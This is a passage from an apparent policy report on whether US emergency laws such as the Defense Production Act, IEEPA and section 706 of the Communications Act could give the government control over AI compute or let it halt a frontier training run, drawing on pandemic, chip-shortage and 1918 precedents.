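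Several bills would create new duties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require certain developers to report incidents to the Commerce Secretary. Representative Jay Obernolte has introduced another bill with Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat. His office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as a risk-based national framework. The bill is consistent with his earlier criticism, which was about using the DPA rather than overseeing AI. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July.

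Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would go further than Biden's order. According to the law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do rather than by how much computing went into it, so a small but dangerous model would count. A company that refused could face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day of refusal, ten times the maximum fine under section 705.

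Warner also proposes that data centres drawing 25 megawatts or more report their electricity and water use every year. If a data centre draws twice the rated power of its chips, 25 megawatts would run about 18,000 H100s, roughly a third of the number that would have triggered a cluster report under Biden's order. Officials could estimate a cluster's size from the electricity figures, but could not tell what its owner was training.

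King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the end of this Congress. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described another proposal, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. It would make companies tell the government how they use AI to develop new models, which Biden's order did not specifically mention.

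## What the pandemic and the 2021 chip shortage showed

The pandemic was the biggest recent test of the Defense Production Act outside the military. Between March 2020 and September 2021, federal agencies put priority ratings on 73 contracts and orders for medical supplies, vaccines, treatments and tests, according to the Government Accountability Office's *COVID-19* (2021). During the 2021 chip shortage, the Commerce Department used the Act mainly as a threat to get information.

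### Ventilators

In late March 2020 President Trump criticised General Motors (GM) over the price of its planned ventilators and the number it expected to make, then authorised the use of the Act against the company. On 8 April the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced a rated contract worth $489.4 million for 30,000 ventilators, or about $16,300 each. Autoblog (2020) reported that the first 6,132 were due by 1 June and the rest by the end of August. GM finished the order at the start of September.

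However, GM had already been working voluntarily with Ventec, a small ventilator maker, since 20 March, according to Gardner Business Media's *GM Inks $490 Million Ventilator Contract Under Defense Production Act*. KPBS's *GM Will Build 30,000 Ventilators For U.S. Government* (2020) notes that GM had also indicated it would mass-produce ventilators whether or not the government ordered it to. The contract gave GM a guaranteed buyer, and the rating let it move ahead of other customers for parts. Both probably helped, but nobody has published figures on how much sooner the parts arrived.

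General Electric, working with Ford, took a similar rated contract for 50,000 ventilators by 13 July, according to AHA's *HHS adds ventilator deal with GE*. The two partnerships accounted for about 44% of the roughly 181,000 ventilators that HHS initially ordered under rated contracts. GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2020) notes that the carmakers had spare capacity. They could switch idle plants and workers to ventilators without diverting resources from other patients.

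Demand then fell, and HHS cut two of its nine ventilator contracts. HHS did not give GAO detailed delivery records. In the summary of its report, GAO cites officials as saying that "nearly all" the ventilators had arrived by September 2020, but in the body it says only "the majority".

### Masks

HHS gave 3M a $172.9 million rated contract on 26 March 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) then placed six rated orders with the company, worth $104.3 million in total, between April and August. FEMA told GAO that 166.5 million respirators had arrived by 10 September. *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown, 2022) reports that the administration used the Act to make 3M ship 167 million respirators from its factories in China. These were presumably the same respirators that FEMA counted.

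A rating binds an American company that owns a factory in China, though it has no legal force over the factory itself. The government could use the same approach with a US cloud company's data centres abroad. The host country could still obstruct it, just as China could have stopped the masks from leaving.

US production of N95 respirators rose from about 46 million a month in March 2020 to 281 million a month by May 2021. GAO attributes just over 50 million of that increase, a little over a fifth, to four federally supported expansion projects. Those gains came from subsidies rather than priority ratings. Manufacturers' own investments supplied most of the rest, although some may have invested because the government had ordered nearly 900 million respirators.

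Even the subsidies mostly came from outside the Act. The government put about $3.1 billion into 60 projects to expand medical production, but only six of them, worth about $200 million, used Title III.

GAO interviewed six companies that had received expansion money. Five said it let them expand faster than they could have alone, and three said they would not have invested without it. The companies had an interest in the programme, and GAO cautions that its small sample does not represent the industry. Still, the three companies' answers are better evidence that government action made a difference than the GM contract is, since GM had said it would go ahead anyway.

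The effect of the ratings is harder to measure. In 2020 GAO found 25 rated contracts for medical supplies, but the federal procurement database listed only four of them as rated. Without a reliable list, nobody could compare deliveries under rated and unrated contracts. GAO concluded that much was unknown about how well the Act worked.

### FEMA's export rule

On 3 April 2020, Trump ordered FEMA to keep scarce protective equipment in the country. A week later, FEMA published an allocation order covering surgical masks, medical gloves and several kinds of respirator. The Hudson Institute cites the order as an example of a power governments rarely use.

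Customs officers held each outgoing commercial shipment while FEMA decided whether to release it, return it for domestic use or buy it through a rated order. Manufacturers could keep supplying long-standing foreign customers if they sold at least 80% of their US output of the item domestically. On 21 April FEMA added further exemptions, including one for shipments to Canada and Mexico. An updated rule in August ran until the end of the year.

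The rule was issued quickly, but shortages persisted. In early September FEMA still had unfilled requests from states and other jurisdictions for 2.7 million medical N95 respirators, 15.8 million surgical masks and 149.3 million nitrile gloves. Almost all the gloves came from abroad, so there was little US production for an export rule to keep in the country. GAO does not estimate how many masks the rule kept in the country or how many foreign hospitals went without them.

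A government that wanted to stop a training run could cite FEMA's rule as proof that "allocate" can include a prohibition. But FEMA was responding to a real shortage and keeping the goods for American users, which fits the developer's argument that allocating means distributing.

The Act also forbids people to hoard materials the government has designated as scarce, or to stockpile them to resell above the prevailing market price. The Justice Department charged a New York resident under this provision on 24 April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19*. In one case, officials seized more than 100,000 face masks and 500,000 pairs of gloves. The government could presumably designate AI chips too, but it would be hard to prove that a frontier developer had bought more than its business reasonably needed.

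### Vaccines

Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine programme, signed large contracts with six companies or partnerships in 2020. Bown's list shows that several ratings came after the contracts:

| Vaccine maker | Contract in 2020 | Value | Doses | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novavax | 6 July | $1.60 billion | 100 million | 10 September |
| Pfizer | 21 July | $1.95 billion | 100 million | None on this contract |
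| Sanofi and GSK | 30 July | $2.04 billion | 100 million | Date unclear |
| Johnson & Johnson | 5 August | $1.00 billion | 100 million | 21 September |
| Moderna | 11 August | $1.53 billion | 100 million | 8 September |
| AstraZeneca | 28 October | $1.20 billion | 300 million | 28 October |

Pfizer refused a rating at first, which allows a rough comparison with Moderna, which had held one since September 2020. By the end of February 2021, Pfizer had supplied the government with 48 million doses and Moderna had supplied 55 million. But Moderna may have needed the help more, because it had never brought a product to market and relied on contractors, whereas Pfizer made its US doses in its own plants.

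Pfizer then had trouble getting supplies, and its chief executive asked for a rating. The company got one on 22 December with its second contract, worth $2.01 billion for another 100 million doses. Bown suggests that its rivals' priority ratings may have caused the supply trouble. If so, the ratings were creating demand for more ratings, as they had in 1941.

GAO's *COVID-19 Vaccines* reports that most of the six companies said ratings had helped them get a steady supply of materials. But FreightWaves reported that some manufacturers still waited weeks for critical ingredients. Money probably mattered more than ratings. The programme paid several companies to prepare factories before their trials had finished, so that production could start as soon as regulators approved a vaccine. Pfizer took no such payment, but it had a guaranteed buyer if its vaccine worked.

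The early US lead did not last. By the end of 2021, US plants had made about 1 billion doses, compared with 2.5 billion in Europe and 1.6 billion in India. Contamination at one large US plant was partly to blame, and Pfizer and Moderna did much of their later expansion in Europe. Bown also points out that suppliers could not charge more for rated orders, so a long period of rated demand at a low fixed price would give them less reason to build new capacity. He thinks the government should have paid more suppliers directly to expand, as it did in October 2020 with a $32 million contract for Cytiva, which makes equipment and materials for vaccine production.

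### The customers who waited

Catalent, a contractor in Indiana, filled vials for Moderna and Johnson & Johnson. It had also reserved capacity for Tepezza, the only approved drug for thyroid eye disease, which can cause double vision and bulging eyes. In December 2020, a rated vaccine order forced Catalent to break its contract with Tepezza's maker, Horizon.

CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption* reports that about 2,000 patients may have gone more than four months without the drug. One of them, a woman in Minnesota who had received six of her eight doses, stopped driving on freeways when her sight began to blur again. Supplies resumed in April 2021, after regulators approved larger-scale production.

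The Commerce Department reasoned in 2014 that a supplier would probably suffer no net loss from replacing one order with another. That may have been true of Catalent, but Horizon lost its production slots and its patients lost their treatment. Bown could not establish how many other contracts companies broke because of the ratings.

Federal officials told GAO in early 2021 that vaccine ratings were beginning to crowd out other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. HHS replied that the main cause of the shortages was worldwide demand. Both could be true, since demand can cause a shortage and ratings then determine who bears it.

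In the spring of 2020, more than ten companies with priority ratings also competed with one another for the same meltblown fabric, a filter material used in both respirators and ventilators. The ratings did not determine which company should get it, so HHS officials helped the companies find other suppliers and production methods. Officials intervened similarly in the supply of vaccine inputs. The head of MilliporeSigma, a major supplier, described almost daily contact with "colonels and majors" as his company rationed its products.

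The effects reached other countries too. In February 2021 the Biden administration announced it was extending Pfizer's priority to filling pumps and filtration equipment. Foreign vaccine makers bought from many of the same American suppliers, but their orders had no priority rating. In April the head of the Serum Institute of India, the country's biggest vaccine maker, accused the United States of an "export embargo". French president Emmanuel Macron also complained of a ban.

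Bown considers these accusations factually wrong, because the United States had not banned exports. Still, a foreign customer at the back of the queue may get nothing for months, which has much the same effect as a ban. Shortages would have existed anyway, and the ratings let foreign manufacturers blame the United States when they missed their targets. The US government shipped some supplies to the Serum Institute and to CureVac in Germany in the spring. On 4 June it removed the ratings from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, none of which had US authorisation for its vaccine.

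### The chip questionnaire

Early in the pandemic, carmakers expected sales to collapse and cut their chip orders, while demand for computers and other electronics rose. When car sales recovered, chipmakers had already committed much of their capacity to other customers. By 2021, carmakers were stopping assembly lines because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars.

On 24 September 2021 the Commerce Department published a questionnaire for companies that made or used chips, with replies due by 8 November. The department asked manufacturers about their output, inventories, delivery times and largest customers, and asked buyers what they had in stock and what they could not get. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she could use the Act's information power, section 705, if companies did not cooperate.

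More than 150 responded, including nearly every major chip maker. TSMC said it had not disclosed information about individual customers. The threat got Commerce a useful overall picture without an order, which would have been hard to enforce against a company in Taiwan. The threat was less effective at getting the details officials would need to decide whose chips should go to whom.

Commerce published its findings in January 2022. Buyers' median inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. A car plant with 40 days of chips in stock can keep running through a month-long shutdown at its supplier, but with five days it may have to close within a week. The median buyer's demand was as much as 17% higher than in 2019. Most chip factories were running at 90% of capacity or more, and Commerce identified the lack of factory capacity as the main bottleneck.

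### Why ratings could not end the shortage

Suppose a chip factory can make 100 batches a month and has orders for 117. If it shares the chips evenly, each customer gets about 85% of its order. The government then gives some of the orders a priority rating, and the factory has to fill those completely.

| Batches on rated orders | Left for unrated orders | Share of each unrated order filled | Total shortfall |
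|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 for 117 | 85% | 17 |
| 10 | 90 for 107 | 84% | 17 |
| 40 | 60 for 77 | 78% | 17 |
| 80 | 20 for 37 | 54% | 17 |

A small rated order does little harm to each of the other customers, so it could be a sensible way to protect medical devices, for example, from a shortage that mostly affects cars. But the total shortfall stays at 17 batches however many orders the government rates, and the remaining customers do worse as the rated share grows. If the government rated all 117, the factory still could not fill them all.

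The United States also had only about 12% of the world's chip-making capacity, so a rating under the Act could not move an American carmaker ahead of other customers at most of the factories that made the chips it needed.

New factories would help, but they take years to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Congress funded more US capacity through a separate law, the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which included $39 billion in manufacturing incentives.

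### What carries over to AI chips

The market for new AI chips resembles the chip market of 2021. Factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced processors, and their memory comes largely from South Korea. A rated order for servers could help an agency at the American end of the supply chain, but it could not increase the number of processors TSMC makes. If several agencies rated their server orders at once, the server makers could compete for the same memory, as the mask and ventilator companies did for fabric.

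Chips already installed in a data centre are more like Catalent's filling line. A rating could quickly give the government use of them, but usually at the expense of a customer who had booked them. The Tepezza case suggests that this customer could be a small company with no alternative supplier rather than a frontier developer with other clusters.

Foreign governments would probably object sooner than they did in 2021. US companies own most of the world's AI compute and rent much of it to customers abroad, who would have no priority if American agencies began placing large rated orders. Officials could reduce the damage by telling allies in advance which services they would protect. The Biden administration began coordinating vaccine supplies with Europe only in March 2021, and with India only in April.

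The government would also need people who knew how to use the powers. When the pandemic began, only three of HHS's 20 contracting officers had experience with ratings, and FEMA's Defense Production Act office had four full-time employees. Participants in a 2019 pandemic exercise led by HHS were unsure how the Act applied to medical shortages, but HHS had not acted on the resulting recommendations before the pandemic response began. The Commerce Department, which would handle compute, has much more practice with ratings, but little of it involves deciding which of two customers should keep a computing cluster.

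## Emergency economic powers over cloud services and AI transactions

While the Defense Production Act gives the government power over American suppliers, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers dealings with foreigners. Presidents have mostly used IEEPA for sanctions, such as freezing a bank account or banning trade with a hostile state, but since 2019 they have also applied it to computing. It is useful when the government is more concerned about who else is renting chips than about getting enough of them.

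### From a foreign threat to an order

IEEPA works in three steps:

1. The president identifies an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States.
2. He declares a national emergency over it.
3. He issues orders to deal with the threat, by controlling property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest".

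The third step is very broad. The U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* gives the president nine powers, including to "investigate", "regulate", "compel" and "prohibit", over almost anything a person might do with the property, including using it. Training a model on rented chips is a use of the chips, even if nobody ships anything abroad.

If a Singaporean company rents 5,000 chips in Ohio from a US cloud company, its lease is property with a foreign interest. The president could therefore order the cloud company to end the lease, limit what the customer does with the chips, or report on the lease under oath. Since 2001 officials have also been able to block property while they investigate, so they could suspend the lease before establishing the facts.

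The penalties are far heavier than those under the Defense Production Act. A company that breaks an order can owe $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A cloud company that kept serving a banned customer under a $108 million lease could therefore owe $216 million. A wilful violation can lead to a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison. A company that obeys an order in good faith cannot be held liable to the customer it cuts off.

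IEEPA makes it much easier for the government to freeze property than to confiscate it. The president can confiscate property only when the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked, and only from foreign parties he determines had a part in the hostilities or attack. George W. Bush used this power in March 2003 to take Iraqi government funds held in the United States. In peacetime, a president could close a foreign-owned data centre in Texas but could not hand it to the Pentagon. But he could order cloud companies to end certain foreign customers' leases, and an agency could then place a rated order for the chips those customers had been using.

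### Model weights and the exception for information

In 1988, Congress amended IEEPA to exempt trade in publications, films and similar works. In 1994, it widened the exemption to cover "information or informational materials" in any format, whether commercial or not. The statute's examples include photographs, tapes, CD-ROMs and newswire feeds. The president may not use IEEPA to regulate the import or export of such materials "directly or indirectly".

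The exception has already helped stop one technology ban. In 2020 President Trump used IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Two federal judges blocked the Commerce Department's restrictions, partly because the restrictions indirectly regulated the films, photographs and other material that users shared.

A model's outputs arguably qualify for the same protection, since an essay or picture that a model produces for a user in Brazil is information in the ordinary sense of the word. But the Treasury's sanctions rules generally limit the exception to works that already exist when the deal is made, and a chatbot writes its answer only after the customer asks for it. The government could also argue that it was restricting a service rather than the text the service produces.

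Model weights are a harder case. They are a file of numbers that a developer can copy onto a disk or publish online, and the statute does not require information to be human-readable. But people read or watch most of the items on the statutory list, while weights are useful mainly because a computer can run them.

The exception also leaves out exports that other laws control for certain security reasons, which could include some weights. It identifies those controls by citing two sections of an export law that Congress repealed in 2018, so a developer could argue that this carve-out no longer covers anything. A court would more likely apply it to the export controls that replaced the old ones, since Congress is unlikely to have meant the repeal to exempt weapons blueprints. The claim to protection is therefore strongest for weights that a developer has already published and weakest for secret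 weights under export control.

The exception would be less useful against an order to stop a training run, because it protects imports and exports, and a run inside the United States exports nothing while it is under way. A foreign customer could argue that stopping the run indirectly prevents the export of the finished weights, as the TikTok restrictions indirectly affected videos, but the weights would not yet be finished.

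### Foreign technology coming in, foreign customers renting

President Trump's Executive Order 13873, of 15 May 2019, concerns technology coming into the United States. It covers information and communications technology from suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries, according to the American Presidency Project's *Notice—Continuation of the National Emergency* (2025). Under the order, the Commerce Department can prohibit deals involving such technology or attach conditions to them. It could presumably stop a US cloud company from buying Chinese AI servers, for example, or from hosting a Chinese developer's model.

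Commerce used this power sparingly at first. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024) describes the responsible office as new and its enforcement as limited. Later that year Commerce banned the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, and in January 2025 it issued rules against Chinese and Russian technology in internet-connected cars. The order remains in force, and Trump renewed the emergency behind it for another year in the White House's *Notice of May 11, 2026*. The order gives the government little power over an American model running on American-owned chips.

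Executive Order 13984 covers foreigners who rent American servers. Trump signed it on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, and based it on the 2015 national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. Hackers abroad can rent a US server, attack a hospital from it and move to another before investigators catch up. If they rent through a foreign reseller, there may be no record of who they are. The order directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and allowing officials to cut off some of those customers.

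Executive Order 13984 is also still in force. The March 2026 renewal of the cyber emergency lists it among the steps presidents have taken (Federal Register, 2026). But the order mostly instructs Commerce to write rules, and until Commerce finishes them, cloud companies do not have to check anyone's identity under it.

### What the cloud rule would have required

On 29 January 2024, the Commerce Department published its proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It combined the 2021 order with instructions from Biden's 2023 order on AI to have cloud companies report foreigners who trained large models.

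The rule covered companies that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. Microsoft would have had to check a foreign company that rented chips from it, but Anthropic apparently would not have had to check one that only sent questions to Claude.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) reproduces the text. If a foreign company wanted to train a large model, the provider would have had to:

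1. Collect and verify the customer's name, address, payment details, contact details and owners before opening the account, and record the internet addresses it used.
2. Report to Commerce within 15 days of the deal, or of learning that it could produce a large model useful for cyberattacks.
3. State the estimated number of operations in the run, its expected start and end dates, the kind of chip, and how the customer would protect the weights. The provider would also have had to disclose relevant security breaches over the previous four years.
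4. Answer any further questions from Commerce within another 15 days.

Commerce planned to define a "large" model in separate rules that it could update. A run that began below the threshold would have become reportable if the developer changed the training method or discovered new abilities partway through. The rule would also have covered a US company that invested in a foreign developer by giving it computing credits. A provider with a good programme for preventing abuse could have received an exemption from the identity checks, but not from the training reports.

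None of this required the customer to wait for permission. If the customer in the earlier example signed the contract on the day its 29-day run on 50,000 H100s began, Commerce might receive the report on day 15. If Commerce asked a question that same day, the answer could arrive on day 30, after the run had finished. This is still much faster than the quarterly reports that Commerce proposed for US developers.

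The identity rules would have exempted an account only if the customer and all its "beneficial owners" were American. A beneficial owner was an individual who exercised substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25% of it. A single foreign investor with 25% of a US start-up would therefore have brought its account under the rules, but four foreign investors with 20% each would not have met the ownership threshold, even though they owned 80% of the company together.

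### Cutting off a customer or a country

The proposed rule also gave Commerce two "special measures". Commerce could ban or restrict cloud accounts for a particular foreigner who had shown a pattern of using US cloud services for cyberattacks or supplying them to attackers. It could also restrict accounts for people in a whole country if a significant number of people there did the same.

Commerce would first have to investigate, consult other departments and publish its reasons. It would also have to consider the cost to US providers and to legitimate business in the country. A measure could last up to 365 days before officials had to renew it. Providers would have 180 days after the decision to comply, so a 90-day training run already under way could finish before the ban took effect.

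The grounds were also narrow. A foreign laboratory that trained a very capable model but had no connection to cyberattacks would not have met either test. A president who wanted to stop such a laboratory could instead issue a new order under IEEPA, without the six-month delay.

Cloud companies and their customers doubted the whole scheme. Some commenters told Commerce that skilled hackers would get around identity checks, and others said that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order, calling such checks costly and ineffective at reducing abuse at scale. The criticism is stronger for small accounts than for large training runs. A hacker can rent one server with a stolen credit card, but a customer who wants 50,000 chips for a month has to negotiate a large contract with a provider that will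 already want to know who is paying.

The rule remains a proposal. When Trump revoked Biden's order, he removed the instruction to require training reports, but the instruction on identity checks survives in the 2021 order. In January 2026 a House member drafted a bill, U.S. Congress' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), that would order Commerce to make providers verify foreign customers. The bill would have little purpose if the 2024 rule were in force.

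Commerce has since turned to export controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule addresses much of the same concern about remote access, but it targets those countries rather than foreign customers generally.

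### What the tariff ruling changed

On 20 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then put tariffs on imports from nearly every country. He relied on the statute's power to "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property.

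Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, and that Congress grants the power to tax explicitly and with limits. None of the nine verbs IEEPA uses to grant powers refers to taxes or duties. The statute applies the same verbs to exports. The Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports, so reading "regulate" to include taxation would make part of the law unconstitutional.

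Only three justices, Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, reasoning that Congress would not delegate such a large power in vague language. The Court had previously used the doctrine to block the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans and a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people. Roberts rejected the arguments that the doctrine does not apply to emergency laws, or to tariffs because they affect foreign relations. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation and thought the doctrine unnecessary.

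Most cloud orders should survive this ruling. The majority declined to set the limits of the power to regulate imports, but it described the nine verbs as tools for "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". Closing a foreign hacker's account clearly does the first. Identity checks on foreign customers fit the second, and the statute separately authorises demands for records and reports. But a 10% levy on foreigners' computing time would look like a tax and probably fail.

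An order with large effects inside the United States would be more vulnerable in court. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would probably want clear authority for it, and the other three justices in the majority read this statute closely. The three dissenters would have given the president more latitude in foreign affairs, but that reasoning is weaker for a more domestic order.

### Can it reach an American training run?

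IEEPA requires a foreign threat and a foreign interest in the property involved. The president would need both to use it to stop a US developer from training a model in the United States on chips rented from a US cloud company.

The president could cite the threat that foreign spies might steal the model's weights or that foreign hackers would use the model. Judges seldom question a president's declaration of an emergency, and in the tariff case the government argued that they could not review one. But the order must also deal with the threat he has declared. In 2025 the Court of International Trade, where one of the tariff cases began, rejected the drug-trafficking tariffs partly because taxing lawful imports did not itself deal with smuggling. The developer could similarly argue that better security deals with theft, and that a halt would only punish the company the spies stole from.

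The foreign interest could come from several places, and some would justify much more than others:

| Foreign link | Property with a foreign interest | Order that would probably fit |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company commissions the model | The contract and the resulting weights | Stop work on the model |
| A foreign bank holds the chips as security for a loan | The loan and the chips | Restrict dealings between the bank and the owner; a halt is arguable |
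| A foreign fund owns 5% of the developer | The fund's shares | Freeze the shares |
| Foreign engineers work on the run | Their pay and stock | Bar the developer from employing particular people |
| Foreigners subscribe to the developer's existing models | Their accounts | Close the accounts |

The government's best argument for going further is based on the word "any". Congress set no minimum size for a foreign interest and did not limit the president to orders against the foreigner who holds it. Courts have also looked beyond formal ownership. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the government freeze the assets of the Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity. The charity was an American corporation, but it held its money for the benefit of people abroad.

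The developer would reply that it is not holding its chips or weights for anyone abroad, because shareholders own shares in a company rather than its equipment. Similarly, the Treasury's sanctions rules treat a sanctioned person as having an interest in all of a company's property only if sanctioned people own at least half of the company. Almost every large listed company in the United States has some foreign shareholders, so if a small holding were enough, IEEPA would let a president direct most of corporate America. Roberts would expect Congress to grant that kind of power explicitly.

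Existing practice favours the developer too. The Justice Department's Data Security Program, which rests on IEEPA, restricts certain foreigners' access to sensitive American data. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises data centre developers to check whether their suppliers, employees or investors could give those foreigners access. A company with this problem has to change who can see the data, but it does not have to close.

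Still, an order aimed only at foreigners can affect everyone. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from certain Anthropic models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from the rest at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). An IEEPA order that removed a developer's foreign engineers could likewise interrupt a run if the remaining staff could not manage it. The developer could replace the engineers, and might similarly repay a foreign lender or drop a foreign client, but each of these steps would take time.

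IEEPA probably lets a president stop a training run that a US company is doing for a foreign customer, but probably not one 
just because foreigners own a few per cent of the developer or will later buy access to the model. A foreign bank with a claim on the chips is the hardest case, because its interest is in the machines themselves.

A president who wanted to slow an American developer might have more success by blocking chip imports. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, and the statute expressly covers importation. An order blocking further imports for a particular developer would at least concern foreign commerce, provided a foreign seller still had an interest in the chips when they arrived. But it would not affect chips already in data centres, and a developer that rents its compute could keep training on them.

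## Wartime powers over communications and the internet kill-switch debate

IEEPA gives a president little control over chips already installed in American data centres. Communications law might give him more, because customers reach those chips over wires. The government used a communications power most ambitiously in 1918, when it took over the country's telephone and telegraph companies for a year.

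### The 1918 takeover

Albert Burleson, President Wilson's Postmaster General, had long wanted the government to own the telephone network. In June 1918, he made a new argument based on the First World War, telling Congress that federal control would keep secrets from spies and protect military communications from disruption (Janson and Yoo, *The Wires Go to War*, 2013).

Congress passed a joint resolution letting the president take over any telegraph, telephone, cable or radio system for the rest of the war, in return for just compensation. Wilson had promised to use the power only if telegraph workers went on strike. He signed the resolution on 16 July and six days later ordered the takeover of every telephone and telegraph company, effective at midnight on 31 July. AT&T's Bell System alone had property worth about $1.2 billion, according to the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Government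 Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*.

The Post Office had no experience running a telephone network. Burleson told the companies to carry on as usual, with the same employees and managers, and in December he handed operations to a board of industry executives. But when the Commercial Cable Company refused to combine its transatlantic cables with those of its main rival, Western Union, he removed its officers and directors and put a member of the operating board in charge.

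AT&T benefited from the arrangement. The government guaranteed its usual dividend of $8 a share and bore the risk of losses. Burleson introduced installation fees, raised long-distance rates by 20%, and later raised local rates, but the system still lost money. When the arrangement ended, the government owed AT&T $13 million, and the company forgave $4 million of it. An AT&T vice president blamed the loss on costs rising faster than rates, so private management might not have done much better.

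Several states challenged the new rates. South Dakota pointed out that Burleson had ordered the long-distance increase a month after the armistice. In *Dakota Cent. Tel. Co. v. South Dakota* (1919), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld federal authority over rates and refused to consider whether the takeover had been necessary or what had motivated it. But by then customers, unions and state regulators wanted federal control to end. Congress repealed the resolution in July 1919, and the companies got their networks back at the end of the month.

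The government could take control just nine days after Wilson's proclamation because it left nearly everyone in their jobs. That makes 1918 a weak precedent for taking a computing cluster from a hostile owner. Janson and Yoo also conclude that governments struggle to run industries that change quickly and need constant investment. AT&T installed 168,000 telephones in the first quarter of 1919, at about $150 of capital each, or $25 million. An AI company's need for new equipment is far greater.

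### Section 706, clause by clause

The 1918 resolution lapsed with the war. The permanent law is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. § 606). It originally covered urgent messages and radio. Congress added wire facilities in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor.

| Clause | Trigger | What the president can do |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Messages | The United States is engaged in a war | Make carriers give priority to communications essential to defence |
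| (c) Radio | A proclamation of war, a threat of war, public peril, disaster or another national emergency; or a need to preserve neutrality | Suspend regulations, close radio stations, or let a government department use or control them |
| (d) Wires | A proclamation of war or a threat of war involving the United States | Do the same to any "facility or station for wire communication", until six months after the war or threat ends |

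In each case the president must also judge that the step is necessary for national security or defence. Clause (b) makes it a crime to obstruct communications by force in wartime and lets the president use troops to prevent it. Congress can end the wire power early by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto. The Supreme Court later rejected similar arrangements, which puts that limit in doubt.

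The government must pay for equipment it uses or controls, but the section does not require compensation for equipment it only closes. An owner who thinks the president's offer is too low receives 75 percent of it and has to sue for the rest of what they believe they are owed. A company that wilfully disobeys normally faces a fine of no more than $5,000, though an individual can go to prison for up to a year.

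Franklin Roosevelt invoked these powers three days after Pearl Harbor, when he issued an order on the control of radio stations and the priority of messages. The order remained in force until 1947. *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a commentary by a telecommunications lawyer published in JURIST, wrongly claims that no president has ever invoked the powers. It is right that the Act does not define "war" or "national emergency", which gives the president broad discretion.

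The wire clause would give a president more power over computing equipment than the radio clause, but it requires at least a threat of war. The radio clause is easier to trigger but barely applies to a data centre connected by fibre. Although servers emit some radio waves, the clause lets the president close only radio stations and devices that could serve as navigational aids more than five miles away.

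### Is a data centre a facility for wire communication?

The FCC's *Communications Act 1934* (1934) defines wire communication as the transmission of "writing, signs, signals, pictures, and sounds of all kinds" by wire, cable or a similar connection, including the facilities and services "incidental to such transmission".

The wire clause easily covers a data centre's fibre links to the outside world. Brookings' *Could Donald Trump claim a national security threat* reads the clause as covering internet networks. It probably also covers a cloud company's private links between its own buildings, because it applies to "any" facility and does not require the owner to be a carrier. The priority clause applies only to carriers, and it may not cover even internet providers, since a federal appeals court ruled in January 2025 that broadband is an information service rather than a telecommunications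 service.

The links inside a cluster are a harder case. The wire clause's literal words cover the cables that carry signals between chips, but they would also cover the wiring in an office printer. The clause also lets the president suspend Federal Communications Commission (FCC) rules for these facilities, which suggests that Congress had telephone and telegraph equipment in mind. Opderbeck, in *Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*, similarly connects the section's reach to the extent of the FCC's authority over the internet. The FCC does not regulate how a developer's chips exchange data during training.

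The government's claim to the chips themselves would be weaker still, because sending an answer to a user is more naturally described as incidental to a model's computation. The government could argue the reverse, but that argument would be hard to apply to most of a training run, when there is no user to answer.

A developer could also cite a 2010 Senate committee report, which Opderbeck quotes. The committee thought the president could shut down a network, but found it "not clear" that he could direct a company outside the communications sector, such as a power generator, to protect its own networks. The committee's opinion of a 1942 law does not bind a court, but it came from senators who otherwise emphasised the law's breadth.

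### What disconnection would do to a training run

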